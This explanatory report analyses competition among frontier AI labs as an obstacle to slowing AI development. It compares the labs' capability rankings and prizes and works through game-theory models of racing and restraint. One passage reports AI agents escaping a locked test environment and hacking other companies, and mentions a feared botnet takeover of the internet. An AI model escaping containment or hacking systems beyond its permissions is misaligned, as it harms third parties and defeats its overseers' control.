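# Competition among frontier AI labs as an obstacle to slowing down

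## What are the leading AI labs racing for, and what would slowing down mean?

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Three American companies lead in December 2026: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google, which makes Gemini. During 2026, senior people at all three said publicly that AI may need to advance more slowly, and that competitive pressure discourages any company from slowing down alone. A harsher reading is that the companies do not want to slow down at all, because the winner of the race stands to gain more than any agreement could offer. A government could help willing labs by brokering a deal to slow down, but it would have to compel unwilling ones.

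### Who is in the race

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 174, five points above the previous record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Within ten days OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched that score, according to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon stood at 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), though Google has released newer models since. Eight points is a real gap, because when Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete.

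Other rankings order the labs differently. In September Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, ranked Google seventh among the labs, behind Meta, SpaceXAI (which makes Grok) and two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.AI. Its revised index, published on October 27, put Anthropic first at 58 and Google's best model at 50. Two days later, *Gemini 4 Carbon Tops an AI Ranking With 60% Hidden Tests* (Linford, 2026) reported a new Google model at 59. Arena measures user preference, which is not the same as capability, by having people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Google held the top three places there in late November, with Meta fourth and Fable 5.2 seventh, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking on a Chinese news site.

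Commentators disagree about which labs are in the lead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter comparison of the companies, called the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later, Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, named Anthropic and Google. The Chinese labs are some months behind, and many of their models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. A leading lab's fear of losing its place is reasonable, because rivals have taken the lead within a few weeks.

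### The prizes

The labs are competing most visibly for revenue. According to Pejic's figures, Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and both were growing by roughly 50% a quarter. This revenue need not all go to one company. Anthropic gets 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models, ChatGPT still leads among consumers, and Google sells much of its AI inside office software and cloud services. With sales growing this fast, a company can lose market share and still earn more than the year before.

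It is less clear whether investment goes to a single winner. Anthropic's stock market debut in November, together with a private share sale, raised $107 billion. Labs need sums like this because they have committed to spending so much on computing power, about $895 billion at Anthropic and $750 billion at OpenAI by Parekh's count. Pejic argues that labs can often use cash directly to improve their models, so a lab with easier access to capital can get further ahead. If so, investment would also tend to go to one winner. That has not happened so far. Investors have valued both Anthropic and OpenAI at more than a trillion dollars, and Google can use money from its other businesses. Talent is even easier to divide among labs. A researcher usually works for one lab at a time, but there are thousands of researchers and no lab can hire them all.

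A lead compounds when AI helps build its successors, because the best model is then also the best tool for making the next one. AI systems now do a growing share of this work, which speeds up progress in a process called recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry and that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer.

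Suppose Lab A is two months ahead of Lab B, and each lab's speed depends only on how good its own current model is. B then follows A's path exactly, two months late. While capability (on some scale) doubles every six months, A's model is about 26% better than B's. Once capability doubles every month, A's model is four times as good. A is still two months ahead, but that lead gives it a much larger advantage. A could then use this advantage to win the customers and investors who pay for computing power, which would lengthen its lead in time as well.

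A two-month lead is plausible. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Wissner-Gross (2026) reported in *Welcome to December 6, 2026* that one outsider who compared the curves put Anthropic about two months ahead. That estimate is rough because each lab measures loss on its own data. Gaps can also close as researchers change employers and labs copy what others publish. On public tests the three leaders drew closer together this autumn, so a runaway lead remains a prediction. But people inside the labs take it seriously, and that may be enough to affect how they behave.

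Influence over rules is the other prize that might go mostly to one winner. A law applies to every company, so two labs that want opposite laws cannot both get them. For now, several labs can influence the rules through ordinary lobbying. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, has proposed a body to set standards for frontier models, and Amodei has drafted principles for legislation. A company whose AI was far ahead of everyone else's might not need to persuade anyone. Mowshowitz thought that AI capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also that it might not. If one company had such AI, the runner-up could still have a successful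 business but no say in how anyone uses the technology.

### Kinds of slowdown

People who agree that AI should slow down often mean different things by it. A pause temporarily stops the training or development of more capable models. Pacing limits how fast capabilities improve, without stopping development. Amodei wants pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

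A limit on AI-driven research is narrower. The lab keeps training models but doesn't use its newest one to improve the next. Anthropic has adopted such a rule as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law, as Parekh pointed out in a December issue of the same newsletter. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists this limit and pacing as separate principles. A lab could obey the limit and still move fast by using human researchers, older models and more computing power.

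Some measures are hard to classify. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). This delay is a stop, but it applies to only one stage of work on one model.

Critics think all of this is far too little. Olle Häggström had earlier compared the industry to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and understood Amodei to be offering to slow to 50. After the 14-day rule, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, corrected the figure to 85, and he still wants the car to stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Much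 of the disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. Amodei believes an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China would allow without a deal.

It also matters who slows. In a unilateral slowdown, one developer slows regardless of what the others do, and it alone loses customers and position. In a coordinated slowdown, several developers slow together, by agreement or under a common rule. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compares a coordinated slowdown to the yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver slows behind a safety car and nobody may overtake. Talk of coordination tends to obscure the fact that a yellow flag favors the driver in front. Those further back give up their chance to pass,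 and they may want something in return.

Amodei's plan moves from action by one company to coordination among several. Anthropic has committed on its own to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a lab. Next, companies in democratic countries would adopt common safety standards and limits on the speed of development. An attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments would follow.

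### Why a lab might go faster than it should

Part of the trouble would exist even if there were only one lab, because a lab that rushes also puts other people at risk. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than whoever causes it. Suppose a lab can earn an extra $1 billion by cutting its safety tests and releasing a model a month early, but the cut adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage. The lab itself would bear a tenth of that damage, $50 billion, in lawsuits and lost business. Its expected loss is therefore $500 million, which is less than the $1 billion it gains, so it comes out ahead by rushing. The expected loss to everyone, including the lab, is $5 billion, five times the lab's gain.

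These numbers are invented, but a lab's accident has already harmed outsiders. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Amodei judged the economic damage to be minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

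The lab in the example has no competitor, so ending competition would not solve the problem. Labs that agreed on a common speed might choose one that suited them but was still too fast for everyone else. Governments therefore have a reason to care about the terms of a deal as well as whether there is one.

Competition adds a second problem, which can be described as a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. For example, two labs might each test new models for six months. One cuts its testing to five months, releases first and takes customers from the other, which then cuts to four. They keep cutting until testing is so thin that a further cut would cost more in failures than it would bring in sales. Neither lab gains by going back to six months alone, since its customers would leave, although both might prefer that both went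 back. The labs have reached a bad equilibrium, which is possible because the definition doesn't require the outcome to be good for the players or anyone else.

In a race to the bottom, rivals lower their safety standards because each fears losing to a less careful competitor. Whether this happens depends on what the market rewards. If staff, customers or the public favour the more careful firm, rivals may raise their standards instead, in a race to the top. Amodei, an Anthropic executive, says that this happens. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He has an interest in saying so, because his firm gains from a reputation for care, and he grants that the race to the bottom is "very real" too. He also admits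 that the strategy has a drawback, because a lab influences the others most when it is in front, and being in front speeds up the whole field.

### Two claims about the labs

The claim that the labs want to slow down together but cannot is weak. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Its 1,171 signatories work at frontier AI companies and include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting a deliberate pace. However, they signed as individual employees, and even a chief executive's signature does not commit the company to anything.

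The strong claim is that the labs would rather win than slow down. On this view, a lab would turn down even a fair and enforceable deal, because whoever came first would gain a compounding lead and power over the rules, and no agreement could offer anything as valuable. This doesn't require anyone to be lying, since an executive may sincerely believe that the world would be safer if everyone slowed down, and safer still with the right company in front.

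Without a binding deal, the two claims predict much the same behaviour, with leaders voicing alarm while their companies keep racing. They differ on what a lab would do with a deal it could trust, and on how hard it would work beforehand to make one possible. The terms of a deal also matter. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A lab might sign an agreement that kept it in first place but refuse one that did not, and such a lab would not fit either claim neatly.

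## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios used the phrase "prisoner's dilemma" in the headline of its story on the labs' calls for a slowdown. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would rather hold back together than race each other. Labs in that position would want a deal, but each would break it unless someone enforced it. Two rivals can also be in a situation where they only need to trust each other to keep a deal, or where neither wants one. Which situation they are in depends on what they stand to win and how dangerous they believe racing to be.

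### Four games

If two labs each either race or hold back, each lab has four possible payoffs, which game theorists label by letter. T (temptation) is what a lab gets if it races alone, R (reward) is what it gets if both hold back, P (punishment) is what it gets if both race, and S (the sucker's payoff) is what it gets if it holds back alone.

If the labs play just once and each knows what the other will do, only the order of these payoffs matters. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985), a study of why states cooperate without a world government, sets out the main orderings and the stories behind their names.

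- **Prisoner's dilemma (T > R > P > S).** The police hold two suspects. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform. Both then serve longer than if they had kept quiet.
- **Stag hunt (R > T > P > S).** Hunters have surrounded a stag. Anyone who leaves to chase a rabbit eats lightly, while the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Each would rather have the stag, but only if the others stay too.
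- **Chicken (T > R > S > P).** Two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but would sooner swerve than crash.
- **Deadlock (T > P > R > S).** Both sides prefer a joint race to joint restraint. Oye's example is two superpowers that would both rather build weapons than control them.

Researchers disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. According to *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), Askell and colleagues argued in 2019 that developers who want good outcomes face a prisoner's dilemma whenever responsible work costs extra. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI systems, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Researchers also disagree about the race between the United States and China. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial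 General Intelligence* (2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma, whereas Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race a trust dilemma, which is close to a stag hunt.

### One race, four sets of risks

A small change in assumptions can turn one game into another, as the following example shows. Two equal labs compete for a prize worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. If there is a disaster, each lab loses 200, whoever caused it. If both slow down and there is no disaster, each earns 30, assuming that two labs sharing a market earn less in total than a single winner would. If both race, each wins half the time.

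Call the risk of disaster q0 if both labs hold back, q1 if one races and q2 if both race. Let these be 5%, 15% and 30%. Each payoff is then an average over disaster and no disaster:

- T = 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 200 = 55
- R = 0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 200 = 18.5
- P = 0.70 × 50 − 0.30 × 200 = −25
- S = 0.85 × 0 − 0.15 × 200 = −30

If the rival holds back, a lab gets 55 by racing and 18.5 by holding back. If the rival races, the lab gets −25 by racing and −30 by holding back. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get −25, when they could have had 18.5 by both holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Changing only the risks produces the other three games.

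| Game | Risk if neither, one or both race | T | R | P | S | What restraint needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5%, 15%, 30% | 55 | 18.5 | −25 | −30 | Enforcement |
| Stag hunt | 5%, 30%, 40% | 10 | 18.5 | −50 | −60 | Assurance |
| Chicken | 5%, 15%, 40% | 55 | 18.5 | −50 | −30 | Someone willing to yield |
| Deadlock | 1%, 3%, 5% | 91 | 27.7 | 37.5 | −6 | A change in payoffs or beliefs |

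The boundaries between the games are close together. The prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken once the risk from both labs racing passes 32%, or a stag hunt if the risk from only one lab racing passes about 27%. Nobody can estimate these risks to within a few percentage points, so two labs with the same information could sincerely disagree about which game they are in.

The game also depends on how much of the damage a lab expects to suffer itself. If the risks are the same as in the stag hunt but each lab suffers damage of 50 in a disaster instead of 200, because outsiders bear the rest, then T is 55, R is 26, P is 10 and S is −15, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the labs lose only the prize in a disaster, each gets 30 from a joint race and 28.5 from a joint slowdown, so they are in deadlock. A law that made labs pay for more of the harm they cause could therefore lead labs that don't want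 a deal to want one, as well as discourage carelessness.

### What restraint needs in each game

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back is worth little because each lab gains 36.5 by breaking it while the other keeps it. If racing always drew a fine of more than 36.5, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did. If inspectors caught cheating only half the time, the fine would have to be more than 73.

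The stag hunt needs no fine, because a lab that knows its rival will hold back wants to hold back too, for a payoff of 18.5 rather than 10. But in the example, holding back is the better choice only if the lab is at least 54% sure that its rival will do the same. Below that, racing is better, and a lab that races out of doubt confirms its rival's doubts. Anything that lets labs see that their rivals are holding back would help, such as outside inspectors or a delay that other labs can check.

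In a game of chicken, a lab that is certain its rival will race does better to hold back (−30) than to race too (−50). Each lab therefore has a reason to convince the other that it can't stop, for instance by signing contracts for computing power that it can't cancel. If both labs commit themselves this way, both race and end up at −50. If one yields, the risk of disaster falls from 40% to 15%, but the lab that yielded bears the loss and its rival gets the prize. Chicken doesn't produce a joint slowdown by itself either, because a lab whose rival has slowed would still rather race.

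Inspections and fines can't make a deal work in deadlock, because neither lab wants one. Oye points out that even one unwilling party is enough to leave nothing to agree on. A government could still force both labs to stop, or it could change what they want. In the example, raising the value of a joint slowdown from 30 to 40 for each lab would be just about enough to change their preferences, and public contracts for labs that kept to an agreed pace are one way to add value. Evidence that the risk of a joint race was above 9% rather than 5% would also change their preferences.

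The weak claim about the labs puts them in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or perhaps chicken, where all of them prefer a joint pause to a joint race. The strong claim, that they would rather win, puts them in deadlock, where they prefer the race. Two of the chief executives have suggested that they prefer a joint pause. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

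Taken at face value, those answers rule out deadlock for both men. They don't settle whether either would keep to a pause that he could secretly break, which is what separates a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei's worry about enforcement suggests that he thinks somebody would cheat. Someone who believes that nobody can arrange a pause also risks nothing by favouring one.

### The argument that it is a stag hunt

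A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, answers two writers who think a deal is hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good, so any arms control agreement would be very unstable. Hunter Ash argued this year that deterrence can't work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", because a rival who secretly built an AI far more capable than people, and kept control of it, would win before anyone could respond.

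The post replies with a small model in which winning the race is worth W and losing it is worth −W. If nobody builds the AI, everyone gets zero. Whoever builds it first loses control of it with probability p, in which case everyone gets −D. Racing against a rival who holds back is then worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is worse than the zero from joint restraint whenever p is greater than W / (W + D).

The game is a stag hunt if the risk of doom is above a threshold, which depends on how bad doom is relative to how good winning is. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's figure of 50% is correct only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

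The algebra is correct, and it shows that a race with a huge prize need not be a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing is, so fear of losing can never turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear does raise how confident a lab must be that its rival will hold back. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and p is 20%. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a lab should hold back when it is at least 44% confident that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be 71% confident. Aschenbrenner's fear of being left behind for good is therefore still a serious obstacle to slowing down, even if he has misidentified the game.

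The model also gives p the same value whether one lab races or both do. This rules out chicken, because joining a race adds no danger and always improves the lab's chance of winning. If competition makes labs cut their testing, a second racer adds danger, and the payoffs may be closer to those in the chicken row of the table.

The calculation also assigns a value of zero to holding back, but a lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts would lose money during a long pause. If the pause cost it as much as winning is worth, the 10% threshold would double to 20%. Pacing would lower the threshold, because labs would go on selling products. If a joint slowdown gave each lab half of what winning is worth, the threshold would fall to 5%. So labs may be in a prisoner's dilemma over a pause but a stag hunt over pacing.

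The ratio of doom to winning also depends on what the people in charge want rather than on any measurement. One reader of the post commented that fast progress could determine whether an individual dies of old age or lives more or less forever. An executive who believes that has a reason to accept a risk that most of the public would refuse.

The labs may not be in the same game. According to a footnote to the post, if one side is the favourite, low risks can put it in deadlock, where it prefers a race to a joint slowdown, while the other side still wants a deal. In the worked example with risks of 5%, 10% and 20%, two equal labs would be in a prisoner's dilemma, because each expects 0 from a joint race and 18.5 from a joint slowdown. But a lab with an 80% chance of winning expects 24 from the race, so it rejects the slowdown. Its rival expects −24 from the race and would do better to drop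 out alone, for −20. It can also be the leader that wants to slow down. In one of the scenarios for states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe while the laggard races to overtake it.

### Does racing serve the racer?

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued more broadly that going fast may be a bad move even for someone who cares only about their own side. She began with an ordinary arms race, a prisoner's dilemma in which building weapons costs one unit and whoever has more weapons takes the other side's ten. Then she added a 50% chance of destroying everything if either side builds. With that risk, a side's expected payoff is 0 if neither builds, −1 if it builds alone, −6 if both build, and −10 if only the other side builds. Each side does best by copying the other, as in a stag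 hunt.

With Grace's numbers, the arms race is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of destruction is below 45% and a stag hunt when it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, each side does best to abstain even if the other builds, so knowing the facts is enough to stop a rational player. Grace says she made the numbers up, and she argues that nobody should take an arms race for granted.

Grace's more surprising case involves a rival that is already racing as fast as it can. In this model, each side divides its effort between safety and capability, and half of one side's safety work also protects the other. Misaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom. The rival is somewhat more likely than you to misuse a success, and putting all your effort into safety would cut your chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. The best move in the model is still to put everything into safety, even though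 these assumptions seem to favor racing, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning.

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how you feel about losing. Suppose winning is worth 100, doom is worth -200, and your safety work would halve the 7% risk of doom if your rival won. Giving up the race is then better only if losing safely is worth more than 79 to you. Someone who mainly wants AI to go well, and thinks the rival's intentions are decent, might value it at 95 and stop racing. A shareholder for whom losing is worth nothing would race. Grace acknowledged this difference in a 2023 essay for Time, writing that most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but that researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care much more.

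Her argument is therefore strongest for the founders and staff who say they joined a lab to make AI safe, and weaker for the company as a business. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives two conditions under which even a well-meaning lab should want to win. If somebody worked out how to align AI, careful companies would have good reason to beat careless ones. A fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a short lead becomes a huge one, would also make the competition a real race.

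Grace returned to the subject in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), where she distinguished what people are doing from what is in their interest. Rival cities may race to drag the largest wooden horse through their gates, but their hurry doesn't show whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. Similarly, the labs' speed doesn't prove that speed is good for them.

Oye relayed almost the opposite advice from Harrison Wagner, another scholar of international relations. In Wagner's view, anyone who sees a conflict should first suspect deadlock, and only then ask why the two sides missed a deal that both wanted. Both warnings apply to the labs. Racing by both sides is a Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and deadlock, so we can't tell which game the labs are in just by seeing them race.

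### Playing more than once

The analysis so far assumes that the labs choose only once, but real labs release new models every few months and can respond to each other. Suppose they face the prisoner's dilemma from the table again with each generation of models, and both hold back until one of them races, after which both race for good. The lab that races first gets 55 once and −25 in every later round, instead of 18.5 every round. If we treat the payoffs as a score for each round and ignore the chance that a disaster ends the game, racing first leaves a lab worse off as long as each round counts for at least 46% as much as the one before.

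Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, add that in games of this kind joint restraint must also be better than an even chance of being the cheat or the victim. Otherwise the players could do as well by taking turns exploiting each other. In the example, joint restraint is worth 18.5 and the even chance is worth 12.5. They note that a credible policy of reciprocity, in which a player starts by cooperating and answers cheating in kind, also helps in stag hunts and chicken. In a stag hunt it removes the fear of a double-cross, and in chicken it means that a driver who never swerves will keep crashing. Repetition doesn't help labs in deadlock, because the threatened punishment is a joint race, which they prefer to joint restraint.

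The threat weakens the longer a lab can cheat unnoticed. If a lab could race for three rounds before its rival noticed, the next round would have to count for at least 77% as much as the present one for the threat to work, up from 46%. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result for two profit-maximising firms that can choose any speed between stopping and racing. If the threat to race is believable, the firms can pace forever as long as each earns more that way than in an endless race. Pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, because it can build a lead before its rival reacts.

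The threat of punishment also works only if the labs expect later rounds. A lab that cheats today has a lot to lose if each model generation is one of many. But if the labs think the next model could build its successors and put its owner permanently ahead, there may be no later round in which to punish anyone. Repeated play therefore encourages restraint most while AI improves gradually, and least when the labs expect recursive self-improvement to decide the race soon, which is also when many people would most want them to slow down.

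When competitors copy each other, racing can spread as easily as restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 300 people played a repeated game in pairs. An unsafe move took a player one and a half steps forward instead of one and earned more immediately, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback. Players were more likely to choose unsafe moves after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind took more risks than those in front. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often players chose unsafe moves. The researchers found the effects of copying and falling behind in exploratory analysis, after the data had failed to support their original hypotheses. The game's setbacks also affected only the player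 who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would affect everyone.

### More than two labs

Oye argues that cooperation gets harder as the number of players grows, and the stag hunt shows one reason. The lab in the example should hold back only if it is at least 54% sure that nobody else will race. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 59% with five rivals but 53% with six, so with six the lab should race. Anthropic has six rivals if one counts only OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.AI.

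Even a large number of firms can all stop racing if each can see what the others are doing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh describe firms that can stop for good and that see immediately when another has stopped. Past a certain level of danger, the last firm still racing would prefer to stop. The second-to-last firm knows this, so it can stop and count on the last to follow, and the same reasoning applies to any number of firms. This works only if every firm trusts every other to reason this way, which is hard to expect of seven companies in two countries.

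More competitors can also make a deal more attractive, because each has a smaller chance of winning the race. If the deadlock in the table involved five equal labs, with the same totals of 100 for the winner of a race or 60 shared out in a slowdown, each lab would expect 9 from a joint race and 9.9 from a joint slowdown, even if the extra racers added no danger. The deadlock would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the labs want a deal but any of the five might break it.

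## What do formal models say about competition and safety?

In the two-player games above, a lab either races or holds back, and each combination of choices carries a fixed risk of disaster. Real labs choose how careful to be, and a lab can gain on a rival by being slightly less careful. In most formal models of this choice, competition makes labs less careful. The models differ on whether more competitors make things worse, whether labs should know how their rivals are doing, and whether one lab's restraint leads the others to show restraint too.

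### A race in which teams choose how careful to be

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model that later papers still start from or argue with. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and the race has four steps:

1. Each team gets a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ (the Greek letter mu).
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
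3. Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds a rival's success. Every team gets 0 in a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

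The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If μ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions always beats a fully careful team, even a more capable one. If μ is 10, a strong team can usually win without taking risks.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by d. The follower can win only by setting its safety more than d below the leader's. If it lets the leader win with safety s, it expects s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and is then worth 1 − e to the follower. If it undercuts the leader, its own safety has to be just below s − d, so it expects about s − d. Undercutting doesn't pay as long as

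s − d ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most d/e, or 1 if d/e is more than 1, without letting the follower undercut it. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, its safety rises to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%. The leader wins in both cases, so the danger comes from the follower's threat to undercut it.

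Both teams would prefer a safer race. With an enmity of 0.4, the leader's expected payoff is 0.5 and the follower's is 0.3. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win and get 1, and the follower would get 0.6. But if the leader took full precautions, the follower could cut its own safety to just under 0.8, win the race, and raise its expected payoff from 0.6 to nearly 0.8.

If the follower could make a binding commitment to full precautions, the leader could take them too, and the follower's payoff would double from 0.3 to 0.6 even though it would still lose the race. At an enmity of 1, a lab sees a rival's victory as a total loss, so the follower would get zero whether the leader succeeds or fails and would have no reason of its own to make that commitment.

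### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues work out the equilibrium for three levels of knowledge.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the one race in n that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives the formula for s.

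If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so the weakest teams cut the most corners. If every team knows every team's capability, the best team chooses d/e, where d is its lead over the second-best team, regardless of how many other teams there are.

With μ set at 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
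|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0% | 16% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0% | 36% | 39% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When capabilities are public, this happens because the top two teams tend to be closer in capability. The average gap between them is μ/(n + 1) with n teams, so if μ = 2, it is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, this happens because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose from making its own AI riskier.

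Information about capabilities raises the danger because teams use it to decide when to cut corners. In the table's first row, two teams that don't know their capabilities both take full precautions. If they do know, the winner takes full precautions only when it is far enough ahead of its rival.

There are exceptions. Extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams then take risks and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. With μ at 4 and an enmity of 0.4, the risk falls from 4.1% with two teams to 1.9% with five. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is low. With two teams, μ at 0.5 and an enmity of 0.4, the risk is 76% if each team knows only its own capability, 59% if each knows both, and 38% if neither knows even its own.

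Frontier labs know a good deal about each other from public tests and from staff who change employers, so they are closest to the last column. Enmity is easier to change than this knowledge, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms. A windfall clause is a promise by AI companies to share out any enormous profits, which would make a rival's victory less of a loss.

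The model leaves out a lot. Teams choose their level of safety once and can't react to each other. The model also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* points out, so a team can't escape the harm by losing the race.

### Why one lab's restraint can spread

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, when more firms compete, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed.

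If one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off, according to *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the University of Chicago's summary of the paper.

A simplified example with invented rules shows why. Two labs have equal resources. Each lab's chance of winning is its share of their combined spending on speed. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster equals the fraction of its resources the winner spent on speed. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −1 to each lab. In equilibrium, both labs spend 20% of their resources on speed. Lab A then commits to spending only 10%.

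| | A's speed spending | B's speed spending | Risk of disaster | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slows | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A slows, B doesn't react | 10% | 20% | 17% | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| A slows, B adjusts | 10% | 15.5% | 13% | 0.22 | 0.38 |

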